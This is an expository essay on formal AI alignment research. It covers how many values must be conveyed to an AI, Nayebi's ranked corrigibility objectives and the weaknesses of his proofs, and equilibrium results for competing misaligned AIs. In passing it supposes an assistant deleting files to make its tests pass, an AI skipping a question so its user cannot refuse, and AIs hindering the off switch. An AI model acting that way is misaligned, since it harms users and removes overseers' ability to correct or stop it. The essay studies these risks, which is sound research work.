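| 1 | 10,000 | 18 |
| 100 | 100 | 840 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

The number of values therefore still matters under deference. But deference spreads the questions over time, and Alice only has to answer those about values that come up.

The AI must also recognise when it doesn't know something. If it is wrongly confident that Alice doesn't count work e-mail addresses as private data, it won't ask her. When it does ask, her answer is limited by how well she understands the options, which the AI describes to her. The AI also needs a reason to ask, since an AI with a goal of its own may achieve it better by not giving her the chance to refuse.

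### Choosing fewer values

Nayebi recommends compressing objectives, delegating decisions, or having people reveal their values gradually instead of specifying everything at the start. He expects small sets of values to be enough in many settings. A coding assistant, for example, mainly has to write working, well-documented code and tests. Five values at 6.6 bits each take only 33 bits.

However, an assistant whose only objective is good code might delete someone's files to make its tests pass. Leaving values off the list does no harm if they follow from the ones included, but then conveying the full set would also take little communication. Otherwise, the AI has no reason to respect the omitted values.

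People could also try to reduce the number of states. A commenter in the online discussion suggested using John Wentworth's work on natural latents, which are summary variables that capture what different parts of a system have in common. Nayebi agreed that this fits his advice to compress D into a small set of well-structured variables. For example, a boiler may have a million pressure levels, but an AI that only has to keep it safe might just need to know whether the pressure is above the danger point. This works if nothing else that people care about depends on the exact level.

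His advice to concentrate on safety-critical states has a similar limitation, because it saves work only if testers already know where to look.

### Corrigibility as a small target

Nayebi's main candidate for a small set of values is corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction and shutdown. Nate Soares and colleagues set out five criteria for it in 2015. A corrigible AI shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from using the off switch, doesn't try to get itself switched off, builds only corrigible successors, and otherwise pursues its ordinary goal.

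In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) translates these criteria into five ranked objectives. In the simplest version, the AI makes one decision. It can act at once, shut itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to answer "on" or "off".

| Rank | Objective | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting without an answer or shutting itself off |
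| 2 | Access to the off switch | Minus any change in the expected chance that the switch works |
| 3 | Truthfulness | 1 if everything the AI says is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Low impact | Minus the average expected change in a chosen set of measures, such as whether the power supply still works |
| 5 | Task | How useful the result is, from −B to B |

The AI maximises a weighted sum of these scores. If B is 1 and the smallest possible penalty for impact is 0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. An AI that acts without waiting loses 68 points for deference. At best, it gains 44 points for truthfulness, 21 for low impact and 2 for the task, for a total of 67. It can't gain anything for access to the switch, because waiting already earns the full score there.

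Nayebi proves that an AI with such weights always waits, regardless of what it has observed or how the person decides. Nayebi uses similar arguments to show that the AI never lies and always chooses a message with the least impact.

The person then supplies one bit per action. If Alice takes a minute to consider each proposal, 10,000 actions require 167 hours of her time. Five objectives are enough only because she supplies the rest of her values through her answers.

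Alice's answers also determine whether the AI does any good. Nayebi gives the example of an action worth −2 when shutting down is worth −1. If Alice always says "on", a perfectly corrigible AI produces the worse result every time. To guarantee that the AI does no harm on average, he assumes that she says "off" whenever, given what she knows, the action looks worse than shutting down, and that shutting down isn't harmful on average.

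Another commenter asked whether the list should include not killing everyone, since dead people can't correct an AI. Nayebi replied that this could be one of the measures under low impact, the fourth objective. The commenter thought that ranked it too low. Nayebi said it could go under the second objective instead, though he considered the fourth sufficient. Someone therefore still has to decide which outcomes matter enough to measure.

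The weights must also be large enough to rule out actions that carry small risks. Suppose an action adds one in a million to the chance of a disaster, and the disaster is one of ten measures. The penalty is then one in 10 million. When B is 1, low impact must be weighted more than 20 million times as heavily as the task to rule that action out in every case.

### Can an AI follow a strict ranking?

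The commenter who suggested natural latents also doubted that ranked objectives would work under uncertainty. In a strict ranking, a lower objective matters only when the options tie on every higher one. Almost any action slightly changes the chance of satisfying the first objective later, so ties would be rare and the AI would effectively ignore the lower ones.

Nayebi replied that his first four objectives are tests of a single step. Waiting earns the full score for deference in that round, whatever happens later, so only the task requires long-term planning. The commenter accepted that this works in theory, but thought it would be difficult to build a real AI that considered only the current step when pursuing those four objectives.

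Nayebi's proof for several rounds doesn't make full use of this reply. The AI maximises a sum over all the rounds, in which each round counts γ times as much as the one before. The proof requires the loss from one unsafe step to outweigh anything the AI might gain in every later round on any of the five objectives. Under his conditions on the weights, this is possible only if γ is below 1/11, so a reward three rounds away counts less than a thousandth as much as one now. Nayebi acknowledges a difficulty when γ is 1/2 or more and suggests clipping the rewards, but the limit of 1/11 applies even if the task reward is negligible. A proof might avoid this limit by using the AI's ability to always earn the full score for deference by waiting.

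The theorem also allows for errors in what the AI has learned and in how it plans. Its limit on the probability of an unsafe step is proportional to those errors and grows exponentially with the number of rounds. For ten rounds with γ at 1/12, the limit is 5.6 billion times the errors, multiplied by a further factor that depends on the weights. The theorem's guarantee of benefit to people does not apply in practice, because it requires the best possible task result in every round and no errors.

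Nayebi describes his framework as the first implementable one with provable guarantees over many steps when the AI can't observe everything. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) had already designed a safety layer that adds corrigibility to any utility-maximising agent. He proved that it works in a large set of environments, but not in hostile ones, where something may be strong enough to break it.

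### Competition between misaligned AIs

All these proposals need an AI that has the right objectives, even if it has only a few. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that a user can sometimes do nearly as well with several AIs that all have the wrong objectives as with one that has the right ones.

Suppose Alice must choose an action a, and how well it turns out depends on an unknown state y. Her utility is u(a, y), and the providers of k AIs have utilities U₁ to U_k. Collina and colleagues require some weighted average of the providers' utilities to be close to hers. There must be weights w₁ to w_k, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

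|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and state.

Their example is a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are three companies, and each one's AI values a treatment at its benefit to the patient, plus 0.3 if the company makes the drug. Averaging the three AIs' values adds 0.1 to every drug, so setting c to −0.1 gives exactly the doctor's utility. If exercise, which gets no bonus, is also an option, the smallest possible ε is 0.05.

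Each provider commits to a fixed way of answering, as a company does when it releases a model. Alice knows how every AI will answer and uses the AIs as well as she can. Collina and colleagues prove that if one perfectly aligned AI could lead her to her best action, her average utility in every Nash equilibrium is within 2ε of what that AI would give her. For the doctor choosing between drugs and exercise, the loss is at most 0.1.

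To prove this, suppose one provider switched to being as helpful as possible. Alice would learn and take her best action, whichever provider switched. In an equilibrium, no provider gains by switching, so the weighted average of their utilities wouldn't rise. That average is always within ε of Alice's utility, apart from the constant, so her equilibrium utility is at most 2ε below what her best action would give her.

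Alice only has to learn which action is best, so Nayebi's bounds on reaching agreement about M objectives don't apply. She doesn't have to describe her values to anyone, and nobody needs to know the weights. But the theorem assumes that she and the providers have a common prior and that she can predict how each AI will behave.

In another version, Alice evaluates each AI and then uses only the best one. The guarantee then no longer requires that a perfectly aligned AI could lead her to her best action. In practice, she would have to estimate each AI's usefulness from trial conversations. For five AIs, about 1,060 conversations with each would give estimates accurate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, however many values she has. Those trials would almost certainly not include a disaster that happens once in a million conversations.

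Collina and colleagues also tested whether averaging the answers of imperfect AIs comes close to a target. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then repeated this with up to 100 rewordings of the prompt. The best weighted average of the reworded versions matched the original judgments much more closely than any single version did. They found the same pattern when they compared averages of language models' answers to opinion surveys with people's answers. Averaging helps when the AIs err in different directions, but it can't remove a bias they all share, such as the three companies' preference for drugs over exercise.
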